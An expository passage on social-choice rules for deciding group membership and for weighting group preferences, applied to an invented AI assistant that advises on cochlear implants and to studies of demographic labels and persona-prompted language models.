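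Kasher had earlier proposed a procedure that gives up the liberal principle. It starts with the people whom everyone lists, then keeps adding anyone whom at least one existing member lists, until there is nobody left to add. This gives recognised members a say over newcomers without requiring an official list of members at the start. But one person can stop the procedure by submitting an empty list, because then nobody is on every list and the group stays empty. Once it has started, a single careless or dishonest member can let in any number of people. Kasher and Rubinstein also note that it is hard to justify starting with the people whom everyone lists rather than, for instance, with everyone who claims membership.

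### Dictatorship and oligarchy

Kasher and Rubinstein obtained a much less attractive result from slightly different assumptions. They required every list, including the official one, to include somebody but not everybody. They also made independence stricter, so that a person's status may depend only on opinions about her and no longer on who else is a member. If the rule must also satisfy consensus, the only possible rule is dictatorship, in which one fixed person's list always becomes the official list. The result is related to Arrow's theorem about rankings.

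Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, proves the theorem directly and illustrates it with countries that judge which of them are democracies. Majority voting fails when each of three countries leaves a different one of the three off its list. Each country then appears on two of the three lists, so the majority calls all three democracies, although every country believes that one of them isn't. Self-identification has the same problem, because if each country listed only itself, all three would be on the official list.

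This result is of limited importance to developers because they can often allow a list that includes everyone. If they can't, they have good reason to drop the stricter independence condition. Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, point out that this condition makes no sense for a committee of fixed size. If a review panel has ten places for Deaf signers, a candidate's chances should depend on how much support the other candidates have. The developers could fill the places by approval voting, which selects the ten people who appear on the most ballots.

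Some developers need a partition, with each person in exactly one group. For this case, Kasher and Rubinstein ask each person to divide the society into groups, which need not have names. The rule that combines these divisions must put two people together if everyone does, and must decide whether two people share a group using only opinions about that pair. The only rules that satisfy both conditions are oligarchies, in which two people share a group if and only if every member of some fixed panel puts them together. Majority voting on pairs fails because it can put Ann with Ben and Ben with Cara while keeping Ann and Cara apart, which isn't a partition. If the panel is one person, that person is a dictator. If it includes everyone, each person can veto any pairing, so disagreement tends to produce many small groups. Neither panel is a good way to separate signing Deaf people from implant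 users.

### How much support a claim needs

Samet and Schmeidler developed a family of rules that lie between self-identification and majority voting. Each rule sets a whole number s. A person's view of whether she belongs to the group stands if at least s people, herself included, share it. Otherwise she gets the opposite status. When s = 1, the rule is self-identification. The highest value allowed is one more than half the number of people, rounded down if necessary. At that value, a simple majority decides each case if the number of people is odd. If the number is even, the majority of the other people decides, regardless of the person's own view.

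The following example is invented and doesn't come from their paper. Five people, A to E, say who belongs to the group of signing Deaf people. Everyone agrees that D and E are members. A recently started learning sign language and claims membership, but nobody else agrees. B, who has an implant, also claims membership, and only D agrees. Although C signs fluently, she doesn't regard herself as a member, but the other four do. A, B and D want answer X, and C and E want answer Y. The developers then hold a vote among the members.

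| Support needed (s) | Members | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, E | 3 | 1 | X wins |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 | C, D, E | 1 | 2 | Y wins |

The group's preference has changed from X to Y, although nobody has changed their mind about the answers or about who belongs. Kasher's procedure gives the same tie as s = 2. It starts with D and E, then adds B because D vouches for B, and C because both D and E vouch for C. It leaves out A because nobody vouches for A.

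These rules are equivalent to weighted votes. Everyone has one vote on each person's membership, except that the person concerned has n − 2s + 2 votes, where n is the number of people. Among the five people, each person therefore has five votes on her own membership when s = 1, three when s = 2 and one when s = 3. In a population of 1,000, she has 982 votes even when s = 10, so she and nine others who agree with her can outvote the 990 who disagree.

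Samet and Schmeidler proved that these are the only rules that satisfy four conditions: monotonicity, the stricter form of independence, duality and symmetry. Duality requires the rule to produce the same division whether people list the members or the non-members. Symmetry means that the result can't depend on people's names. None of these conditions explicitly gives people's opinions of themselves a special status, but symmetry allows it because it treats each person as both a voter and a candidate, which preserves the link between a person and her own case. If developers considered that link irrelevant, only simple majority would remain for an odd number of people, and no rule would remain for an even number.

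The theorem leaves the choice of s open. Duality also has the drawback of making it as hard to leave a group as to join it. With s = 2 or s = 3, C becomes a member against her will, and the developers use her vote as evidence of what signing Deaf people want. *Multinary group identification* (Cho and Ju, 2017) describes rules under which everyone starts in some group, can always stay there, and needs other people's consent only to move. If all five start outside the group and joining requires two supporters, including the person herself, the members are B, D and E, and X wins by 2 to 1. Such a rule seems better than duality for a group that people should be free to leave.

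### Letting members decide who the members are

People often respond to a membership dispute by saying that the group should define itself. Samet and Schmeidler express this idea in two ways that avoid circularity.

Exclusive self-determination requires that the list a rule produces stay the same if the people who aren't on it change their opinions about the people who are. In the example with s = 3, A and B are outside the group. If both came to agree with C that she isn't a member, her view would have three supporters and she would drop off the list. The rule fails the requirement because outsiders would have changed the group's membership.

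Affirmative self-determination requires the group's members and its definers to be the same people. To find the definers, one applies the same rule with the roles reversed, counting how many people A judges as she judges herself rather than how many people share A's view of A. A lists four people as members: herself, C, D and E. With s = 3 she therefore qualifies as a definer, although she isn't a member. C denies membership to herself, A and B, so with s = 3 she isn't a definer, although she is a member. With s = 1 the definers and the members are both A, B, D and E.

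Samet and Schmeidler proved that either version, combined with monotonicity, duality and the stricter independence, allows only self-identification. They conclude that a group's right to define itself reduces to each individual's right to define herself as part of it. This conclusion depends heavily on independence. The most natural way for a group to define itself is for recognised members to judge new claimants. A claimant's status then depends on who those members are, and Samet and Schmeidler acknowledge that independence rules this out. A Deaf organisation that wants its members to decide on applications can therefore consistently reject independence, though it would still have to say who its first members are.

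### Several groups and degrees of membership

Developers usually sort people into more than two groups. Cho and Ju study the case where there are at least three groups and each person must belong to exactly one. Their main condition, independence of irrelevant opinions, requires that a person's membership in a group depend only on opinions about who belongs to that group.

Suppose 100 people classify one man. Forty call him a signing Deaf person, 35 an implant user and 25 a person deafened late in life. If the most common opinion decides, he is classified as a signing Deaf person. If the 25 then change their answer to "implant user", he is classified as an implant user by 60 to 40. He has lost his status as a signing Deaf person even though nobody changed their mind about whether he is one, which violates Cho and Ju's condition.

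Cho and Ju proved that if the condition holds and nobody's group is fixed in advance, a single opinion must determine each person's group. If symmetry is also required and there are at least three people, the only possible rule is self-identification. This rule is already common in practice. The United Kingdom's 2011 census let people state their own ethnic group, and the Office for National Statistics explains that ethnicity is subjectively meaningful to the person concerned and can't be measured objectively like age. Cho and Ju reply that this subjectivity could just as well be a reason to ask everyone's opinion about everyone, and they think the axioms provide the justification for self-identification that the statisticians' explanation lacks.

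The justification doesn't apply to the implant assistant, because the result doesn't hold if people can belong to several groups or to none. Tiffani Storrs uses an implant and was also deafened as an adult, and an adult with fading hearing may belong to none of the groups. Once developers allow for such people, many rules that require support from others satisfy Cho and Ju's condition again. The condition is also unsuitable for groups that form a scale. If a club has ordinary and honorary members, someone who thinks a person deserves honorary membership presumably thinks she deserves at least ordinary membership, so that opinion is relevant to both kinds of membership.

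Groups that combine two characteristics cause a different difficulty. The developers could ask who is a Deaf signer, or ask separately who is Deaf and who signs and take the names on both lists. Suppose one judge thinks a woman is Deaf and signs, a second thinks she is Deaf but doesn't sign, and a third thinks she signs but isn't Deaf. A majority considers her Deaf and a majority considers her a signer, but only one judge in three would call her a Deaf signer. Alan Miller's *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification* (2006) studies which rules avoid such conflicts. If a person needs every opinion in some fixed set to be favourable, the two methods agree for groups joined by "and". If one favourable opinion from the set is enough, they agree for groups joined by "or", such as people who use implants or hearing aids. Only rules that rest on a single opinion work for both. Self-identification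 is one of these, so it has a practical advantage for developers who plan to split or merge categories later.

Fioravanti and Tohmé let each person rate everyone's membership, including their own, from 0 to 1. They adapted monotonicity, consensus, independence and the liberal principle to these ratings and proved that the only rule satisfying all four gives each person the degree of membership they assign themselves. Their versions of independence and the liberal principle use a cut-off, such as 0.5, and the proof needs them to hold at every cut-off. They also state that the result holds for versions without a cut-off, but this seems to be wrong. A rule that accepts a person's own rating if it is exactly 0 or 1, and otherwise averages everyone's ratings of them, appears to satisfy those versions too. Under that rule, people who are sure about themselves decide their own status, while borderline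 people get a collective judgment. That may suit people like the adult in the Australian interviews who was unsure whether they were deaf enough.

Degrees of membership also help avoid dictatorship. Fioravanti and Tohmé show that non-dictatorial rules become possible if the ban on listing everybody or nobody excludes only ratings that give everybody 1 or everybody 0. But degrees don't help with contested membership. If half the raters give a child with an implant 1 and the other half give 0, the average of 0.5 makes the child look like a borderline case, although no rater thinks so. Fioravanti (2024), in *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation*, extends degrees to several categories at once, where the same problem can arise.

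### False claims

The rules so far take opinions as given, but people may misreport them if membership brings influence. Cho and Saporiti (2015), in *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification*, asked which rules give people no reason to lie. They assume that someone who thinks B belongs prefers any list with B on it to the same list without B. Under this assumption, the only symmetric rules that give people no reason to lie are of Samet and Schmeidler's kind, which accept a person's view of herself if enough people share it.

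The assumption leaves out what the developers do with the list. Cho and Saporiti's model ends when the members are known, but the developers then ask the members about X and Y. In the example with s = 2, the vote is tied, and A, who wants X, is outside the group. A believes that C is a member. If A instead says that C is not a member, C's own view that she is not a member has two supporters and stands, so she leaves the group. B, D and E remain, and X wins by 2 to 1. A can therefore change the outcome by lying about C, even though the rule is supposed to be safe against such lies.

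Self-identification prevents this, because A's opinion of C no longer has any effect. But it makes it easy for people to lie about their own membership. If 100 signing Deaf people prefer X to Y by 60 to 40, then 21 outsiders who want Y can claim membership and give Y a majority of 61 to 60. Most Deaf children have hearing parents, and a small fraction of those parents would be enough to change the result this way.

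Requiring support stops people who make false claims on their own, but it is much less effective against people who cooperate. The 21 outsiders can vouch for each other, which gives each of them 21 supporters. To exclude them, the developers would have to set s to at least 22. That would also exclude any genuine signer whom fewer than 21 others were willing to support, such as someone who lives far from other Deaf people or recently joined the community.

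Even honest self-identification can produce a list that everyone likes less than another possible list, because people may care more about each other's membership than their own. Samet and Schmeidler describe this problem using two people and a risqué book, but it also applies to group membership. Suppose Ana wants the developers to count her as Deaf, but cares more that they count Ben. Ben wants to be left out, but cares more that Ana is left out. Self-identification puts Ana in and Ben out, though both would prefer the reverse. Samet and Schmeidler show that this can't happen if each person cares most about their own status, but people in a community that argues about who its members are may not.

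### Self-identification or recognition by others

The case for self-identification is weaker than the theorems suggest. Several sets of axioms lead to it, but nearly all include some form of independence, which excludes procedures that communities tend to use, such as admission by existing members. The better arguments for it are practical. It needs one answer from each person, whereas opinion-based rules need everyone's opinion about everyone, which for 1,000 people means a million opinions, most of them about strangers. Self-identification also protects people like B, whom others reject because of an implant, and people like C, who don't want to represent a group they don't identify with.

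Recognition by others can exclude people who sincerely claim to be Deaf but lack the experience the developers hoped to learn about, because being Deaf in the cultural sense is partly a relationship with other people. But the developers would have to decide whose recognition counts. If 900 hearing parents and 100 signers give opinions and the majority decides, the hearing parents determine who is Deaf. If only established signers give opinions, they can keep out people who disagree with them. Suppose they reject signers with implants, who may be more favourable to answer Y. The remaining members will look more united behind X than the wider community is, and the developers won't be able to tell from the vote.

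For some groups neither method is necessary. Whether somebody has an implant is a matter of record, and the developers can check it if a false claim would matter. The cultural group has no such record. A test of sign-language fluency would be objective, but using it would impose language as the criterion for membership. Deaf infants can't identify themselves, so an adult would have to answer for them, and who may do so is a question about representation.

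The method for deciding who belongs should depend on what membership is for. If the developers only want to compare how well the assistant's answers suit different groups, people gain little by falsely claiming membership, and self-identification is adequate. If members get votes or seats on a panel, the developers have reason to ask for more, such as two or three members to vouch for each new one, while letting anyone leave and letting people who know few other members appeal. Vouching deters casual false claims but not organised ones, so the developers would also need to look for sudden waves of new members who vouch mainly for each other.

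Before settling on a rule, the developers could use the test from supervaluationism and work out the group's preference under every rule they consider reasonable. If X wins under all of them, the membership dispute doesn't affect the answer and can stay open. In the example of the five people, the result changes with the rule, so the developers have to choose a value of s and defend it. They should do this before anyone votes, because once they know the votes, choosing s amounts to choosing between X and Y.

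## Whether a group label shows what its members want

Once the developers of the implant assistant have a list of signing Deaf people, they still have to work out what the group prefers. Any group preference depends on the method used to get from many members to one description, and different methods can give different results.

Suppose 100 signing Deaf adults score answer X (equal space for signing and implants) and answer Y (referral first) from 1 to 5. Of these, 55 score X one point above Y, and 45 score Y three points above X. The majority prefers X, but the average score favours Y by 0.8 points. The full distribution of scores shows that the group is divided and that the minority feels more strongly. A group can also reach a position through its own procedure, as the Canadian Association of the Deaf did with its position paper. Such a position can include reasons and conditions that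 scores leave out, but it reflects only the members who took part.

Developers who must choose one answer need something like a majority or an average. If they want to know whether the assistant covers the range of views among signers, they need the distribution, because an average can hide that range. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports a case in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the men chose the second or third of five options, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

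### From the group to the member

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a member's view from the group's average. The sociologist William Robinson showed in 1950 how badly this inference can fail. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less literate than other people. This was because immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

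For a similar reason, a whole population's preferences don't show what its groups prefer. Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical model can swap the shares of two equal groups and still get the population right because the total is a weighted sum, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 gives 50 per cent in either order. Shares of 50 and 50, or 100 and 0, would give the same total. The same problem applies to subgroups within each group. If 55 per cent of signers prefer X, older and younger signers could agree or be sharply split.

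A group label can be a poor guide to what any one member wants, even when the groups clearly differ. Suppose 60 per cent of signers and 45 per cent of implant users prefer X, and the rest prefer Y. The groups are the same size and nobody belongs to both. Someone who guesses X for everyone is right 52.5 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the labels, and guesses X for signers and Y for implant users, is right 57.5 per cent of the time, an improvement of only five percentage points even though the groups differ by 15.

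### Differences between groups and within them

Real ratings show both kinds of variation. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.

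The members of each group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. A developer who asked what women find toxic would therefore get an answer that many women reject.

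Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.229 for averaging the ratings of each answer, 0.158 for using the majority's rating, and 0.039 for keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, which could explain some of its advantage. But averaging leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, and it worked almost as well as keeping everything. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking into account the ratings that differ from the majority's. The experiment measured how toxic the trained models were, with another language model as the judge, so it doesn't show that any group was better represented.

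### How much a label predicts

Researchers had doubts about demographic labels before 2025. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added separate components for demographic groups to a model that predicts how individual raters judge toxic content, but this didn't significantly improve its predictions. Other researchers have reported that raters' backgrounds do matter, and have built datasets such as PRISM and DICES that keep individual ratings instead of merging them.

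*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, which combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety. The safety ratings came from DICES, in which 104 people judged 350 conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and a number identifying the rater.

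When the model was tested on new texts rated by people in its training data, demographic details improved its predictions a little and the rater's identifying number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. When the model was tested on people whose ratings were not in the training data, the details gave almost no advantage over the text alone. If the model had learned how, say, older women rate offensive comments, the details should have improved its predictions for older women outside the training data.

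In further analysis, the small improvement for familiar raters was largest for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education nobody else in the test shared, and there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model was using rare profiles to identify individual raters. A developer of the implant assistant could mistake this for knowledge about a group. If only one rater is a Deaf signer over 60 with an implant, a model that predicts this rater's choices well may have learned only about that person.

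These results are limited because all the raters lived in the United States and the four characteristics leave out many that could matter more. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite in 2023, with demographic details improving predictions and identifying numbers making them worse. None of the five tasks concerned a dispute in which group membership is central. Being a Deaf signer may predict views on cochlear implants much better than being a woman predicts views on politeness, but developers would have to test that with real signers.

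### Asking a model to answer as a group

Recruiting signers takes time and money, so developers may be tempted to have a language model answer as a Deaf signer would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that models used this way can misportray identity groups and make their members sound alike. Several 2026 studies compare such imitations with human data, but none covers the strongest models available by autumn 2026.

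Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy data that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled. Each model rated a text first without instructions about identity and then as a member of a group, such as Black women. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five rating options with the ratings of real members. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, based on how far along the scale the model's probabilities would have to move to match the members' ratings.

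Without a group profile, models trained to follow instructions matched White raters more closely than they matched Black or Asian raters. Adding a profile made almost no difference on average because opposite effects cancelled out. On offensiveness, asking these models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30 per cent of the probability one step further from their ratings. The match with Black women fell by 0.087, the largest drop in the study.

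The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype about who takes offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the profile for Black raters raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were within 0.003 of the average, but the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The profiles often improved the models' politeness ratings, mainly because those ratings had been too low for everyone and the profiles happened to raise them.

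Larger models matched human raters better overall, but they didn't respond to profiles more accurately. Base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, matched every group slightly better when given profiles, which suggests the problem may arise during that training. Switching to base models wouldn't solve it, because without profiles they matched raters less well than instruction-trained models, by 0.077 on average, and adding profiles recovered far less than that.

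*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, which can give a group more than one perspective. The method estimates how a country's people would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. A language model selects relevant characteristics, such as religion or education, and the program forms groups from their combinations. For each group, a language model invents a typical person and writes one to three perspectives that such a person might hold. A model then answers the question from each perspective, and the program averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

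Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with real surveys covering 2,088 questions and 131 countries. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the distance between the estimates and the real answers for four language models, with every group weighted equally and zero meaning a perfect match.

| Version | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
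| Full method | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Same characteristics for every question | 0.289 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.289 |
| No demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| One perspective per group | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |

Using demographic groups helped, but giving each group a single perspective was worse than having no groups, as one would expect if members of the same group disagree. The pattern was less consistent on a subset of questions about health and the environment. On these questions, using the same characteristics every time reduced performance the most for all four models, and Mistral 7B did best with one perspective per group. For medical topics like implants, the choice of characteristics may therefore matter more than the number of perspectives per group.

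The full method weighted groups in three ways: by estimated population share, equally, and with more weight for smaller groups. Equal weighting did best overall, but no difference between the three exceeded 0.01. Equal weighting was almost identical to favouring smaller groups, because the latter weighted each group by one minus its population share and there were about 32 groups per question and country. A group with 1 per cent of the population then gets 3.2 per cent of the weight, and one with 10 per cent gets 2.9 per cent. Population weights did slightly worse partly because the estimates for larger groups tended to be less accurate. Wu and colleagues warn that these results don't make equal weighting a rule of fairness.

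They also checked the estimates for individual groups against survey records, which were available for 79 per cent of them. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries, so some errors cancelled out in the national totals. The method would work poorly for Deaf signers in particular. It estimates a group's size by multiplying the shares of its characteristics, as if they were independent. If one person in 1,000 is profoundly deaf and one in 1,000 signs, it would estimate one deaf signer in a million people, although the two characteristics usually occur together. It then uses a language model to delete implausible combinations, which might remove signers with implants.

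AI models struggle to predict the preferences of online communities, even though people choose to join them. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a description of a community and about four replies to a post, a model had to choose the reply that the community liked best. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Identifying a community from its preferences is evidently much easier. When GPT-4o was shown a pattern of preferences and asked which community it came from, it was right 84 per cent of the time.

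Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers, which is discouraging for a group as small as signing Deaf people. More context improved accuracy, and raw conversations worked better than a summary of the community's values. Membership is also unclear in the test itself, because it infers preferences from votes on comments and Reddit doesn't limit voting to people who regard themselves as members. Reddit also publishes only upvotes minus downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate how many people had voted each way.

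The closest parallel to consulting stakeholders is American rulemaking, in which federal agencies publish proposed regulations and anyone may comment. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments and used 558 cases to test whether models raise the points that people raised. Five models commented on the proposals, first without a role and then as each of seven kinds of stakeholder, such as labour unions or industry. Another model judged which of their claims matched those in the public comments.

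With no assigned role, 18 per cent of GPT-5's claims matched a human claim, and together they covered 38 per cent of the human claims. With the seven roles combined, 20 per cent matched and coverage rose to 60 per cent. The gain in coverage is less impressive than it looks, because most of the models wrote three to six times as many claims when playing roles. The figures also count a match with any commenter, so they don't show that claims written as a union resembled those of real unions.

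Instructions did little to change which side the models took. Where GPT-5 and a union addressed the same point, they took the same side 61 per cent of the time without roles and 56 per cent with them. Other human commenters also agreed with unions relatively rarely, but Spangher and colleagues found that the models did so even less often, including when told to act more like labour advocates.

The models also argued differently from people. Only 5 per cent of the claims by GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 per cent of human claims. Arguments from experience made up 0.8 per cent of its claims, compared with 5.8 per cent for people, and procedural arguments made up 60 per cent, compared with 16 per cent. A simulated panel of Deaf signers could similarly suggest small improvements to answer Y where real signers would reject it and describe their own childhoods.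 Many of the real comments came from organisations, so this test often compared models with positions that groups had reached through their own procedures rather than with what a typical member thinks.

### Finer groups and fewer people

Developers could look for disagreement within broad labels by dividing groups further, for example by separating signers with implants from those without and then dividing each group by age. But each division leaves fewer people to learn from. Occhipinti and colleagues used categories for gender, age, race and education that allow 144 combinations. Their data came from 971 raters, which is fewer than seven per combination even if the raters had been spread evenly, so they never combined more than two characteristics. Because they also had only about six ratings per text, they checked their comparisons with equal numbers of raters per group.

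Real samples are spread unevenly across demographic groups. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) counts raters for each combination of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Of 22 combinations for women, 17 had five or fewer English-language raters, including six with none.

Small samples make estimates unreliable. If 60 per cent of a random sample of 400 signers prefer X, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 points either way. With 25 signers it is about 19 points, so the sample can't show whether most of the group prefers X.

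When only a few members of a group have been asked, statisticians usually use partial pooling, which moves the group's estimate towards the average of a larger population. In a simple version, the group's own result gets a weight of n / (n + k), and the wider average gets the rest. Here n is the number of members asked, and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them, so the average gets more weight when groups tend to be alike. Suppose k is 10, half of all deaf adults prefer X, and 8 of the 10 signers with implants who were asked prefer X. The group's result gets half the weight, and the estimate is 65 per cent instead of 80. If 160 of 200 had preferred X, the estimate would be nearly 79 per cent.

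Partial pooling reduces error on average, but it makes small groups look more like everyone else. This is a serious problem when the developers are consulting a group because its views may be unusual. The developers could pool signers who have implants with other signers instead of with all deaf adults, but this assumes that sharing a language affects their views more than sharing a device. They should report the raw result and the number of people it is based on alongside the pooled estimate.

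Pooling doesn't correct mistakes about membership either. A list of signers might include some people who aren't signers. If they make up a tenth of the list and 30 per cent of them prefer X, compared with 80 per cent of actual signers, then 75 per cent of the whole list prefers X. Asking more people from the same list would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 80. When people disagree about who belongs, there may be no single correct figure.

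### Labels as categories for an audit

Group labels are still useful for auditing how a system treats people, which is a separate question from what those people think. Suppose the implant assistant gives false information in 12 per cent of its replies to Deaf signers and 4 per cent of its replies to hearing parents. Knowing that a user is a signer does little to help predict whether a particular reply is false, since 88 per cent are not. But signers get false information three times as often as hearing parents, and the developers can discover this only by measuring each group separately.

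Wu and Bodhwani similarly consider explicit characteristics most defensible for defining and auditing a reference population, but they object to treating them as evidence that a group shares one standard viewpoint. The harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found is an example of what such an audit can detect, because it did not show in the average, only when they compared results by race and gender.

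An audit still needs enough cases and real members. With 25 replies to each group, the rates above would produce about three false replies to signers and one to parents, a difference that could easily be chance. With 400 replies to each, the counts would be 48 and 16, a difference much less likely to be chance. If the audit is meant to test whether the assistant represents signers' views accurately, signers have to judge the replies, since a model imitating them may share the assistant's mistakes.

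## How drawing and weighting the groups changes the result

A developer who knows what each group prefers still has to combine the groups' preferences into one result. The usual method is a weighted sum. For a choice between two answers, the formula is:

share for X = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The formula multiplies the share of each group's members who prefer X by that group's weight, then adds the results. The weights add up to 1, and X wins if the total is above 50 per cent. Wu and Bodhwani state that for this total to give the preference of the whole population, the groups must form a partition, with each person in exactly one group, and each weight must equal the group's share of the population. They warn against applying the formula to groups that overlap.

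*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary training on pooled comparisons already contains a sum over the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the comparisons.

### Four ways to weight groups

Suppose the stakeholders are 80 hearing parents and 20 signing Deaf adults. Forty per cent of the parents and 65 per cent of the Deaf adults choose answer X (equal space for signing and implants). The rest prefer answer Y (referral first).

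If the developers weight the groups by population, X gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 65 = 45 per cent, and Y wins. This scheme gives every person the same influence, however the developers label them, but it takes the present population as given. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that Indigenous peoples would make up much more of the world's population if genocide hadn't reduced their numbers. He argues that a system that ignores this in effect accepts that "might makes right". Deaf signers could make a similar but milder complaint. After a congress of educators in Milan voted against sign language in 1880, many schools stopped teaching in it, which probably left fewer signers today.

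If the two groups have equal weights, X gets 52.5 per cent and wins. The case for equal weights is that developers may be consulting each group for what it knows or values, and the eightieth parent adds little to what the first twenty said. This is a good reason to listen to both groups equally, but a weaker reason to give them equal power over the result, because each signer then has four times the influence of each parent. The choice between equal and population weights decides the winner here, although the two gave nearly the same estimates of survey answers in the tests in *Demographic Pluralism*.

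Developers could also give extra weight to a group disadvantaged by past treatment, which would respond to Baum's point about history. In the example, X wins once the signers' weight passes 40 per cent, twice their share of the population. A specific number is hard to defend, because a history of bad treatment may justify some extra weight but doesn't establish whether the group's total weight should be 35 or 45 per cent.

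The remaining option is to choose the answer that gives the worst-off group the highest average score. This requires scores for how well each answer serves people, not just which answer they prefer. Suppose parents average 6 out of 10 under X and 8 under Y, while signers average 5 under X and 2 under Y. The population average is higher under Y, at 6.8 against 5.8, but the rule selects X because signers are the worse-off group under both answers and do better under X. The case for the rule is that a large group's modest gain shouldn't outweigh a small group's serious loss. The objection is that it ignores how well everyone else does. If Y gave signers 4.9 and parents 10, the rule would still select X. It also assumes that a score of 5 means the same for a signer as for a parent, which is difficult to establish.

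### Splitting a group

If every group gets equal weight, the size of that weight depends on how many groups the developers recognise. The table shows the results when the developers group the same 100 people in different ways and each person's preferences stay the same.

| Groups | Share for X, population weights | Share for X, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, signers | 45% | 52.5% |
| Parents in two identical halves, signers | 45% | 48.3% |
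| Parents, signers in two identical halves | 45% | 56.7% |
| Five parents who prefer X, other parents, signers | 45% | 67% |

Population weights give 45 per cent every time, because a group that splits also divides its weight. With equal weights, a group that splits in two gets two shares of the total instead of one. The effect is largest in the last row, where five parents who all prefer X form their own group and receive a third of the influence, although they are a twentieth of the population.

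Developers may have honest reasons for splitting a stakeholder group. Parents of newborns and parents of school-age children face different decisions, so separating them could be useful for an audit. The split is harmless there, but it can reverse the result if each category also gets equal weight when preferences are aggregated.

### People who belong to several groups

Overlap between groups causes a different error. In another invented example, three people belong only to group G (signers, say), three only to group H (implant users), and three to both. The three who belong to both groups and one who belongs only to G prefer X. The other five prefer Y, so Y wins a simple count by 5 to 4.

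Now suppose the developers count each group separately and add the totals. Four of G's six members prefer X, and so do three of H's six. X gets 7 votes out of 12, or 58 per cent. It wins because this method counts the three people in both groups twice.

One remedy is to split each person's weight among their groups. The three people in both groups then count as half a vote in each. X gets 2.5 votes in G and 1.5 in H, for a total of 4 out of 9, and Y wins again. Whenever each person's parts add up to one, the total is just a headcount, so the remedy removes the double counting by removing any effect the groups had. It also misrepresents each group's preferences. H is evenly divided when all its members count fully, but with split weights X gets only a third of H's vote, even though an implant user who signs is a full member of both groups.

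Another remedy is to treat each combination of memberships as a separate group, so that everyone belongs to exactly one of G only, H only, or both. Each of these groups has three members here, so equal weights also give X 4 out of 9. But if only one person belonged to both G and H, equal weights would give that person a third of the influence. Weighting by population would prevent this, but it would again produce a headcount. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,023 combinations, not counting people who belong to none, and most samples would leave many of them empty.

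In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) aim to serve every listed group well at the same time instead of adding the groups up. Their method can give different users different answers. It keeps a set of probabilities for the candidate answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the probabilities of all that user's groups, asks for one comparison and updates the probabilities. They prove that, with enough data, no fixed mix of answers will be much more popular within any listed group than what its members receive. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups require more.

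A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees and measured distortion, which is the welfare a group would get from its best fixed mix divided by the welfare it actually gets. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with one that ignores groups. Their best fixed mix would therefore have made that group about 8 per cent better off in the first case and 28 per cent in the second.

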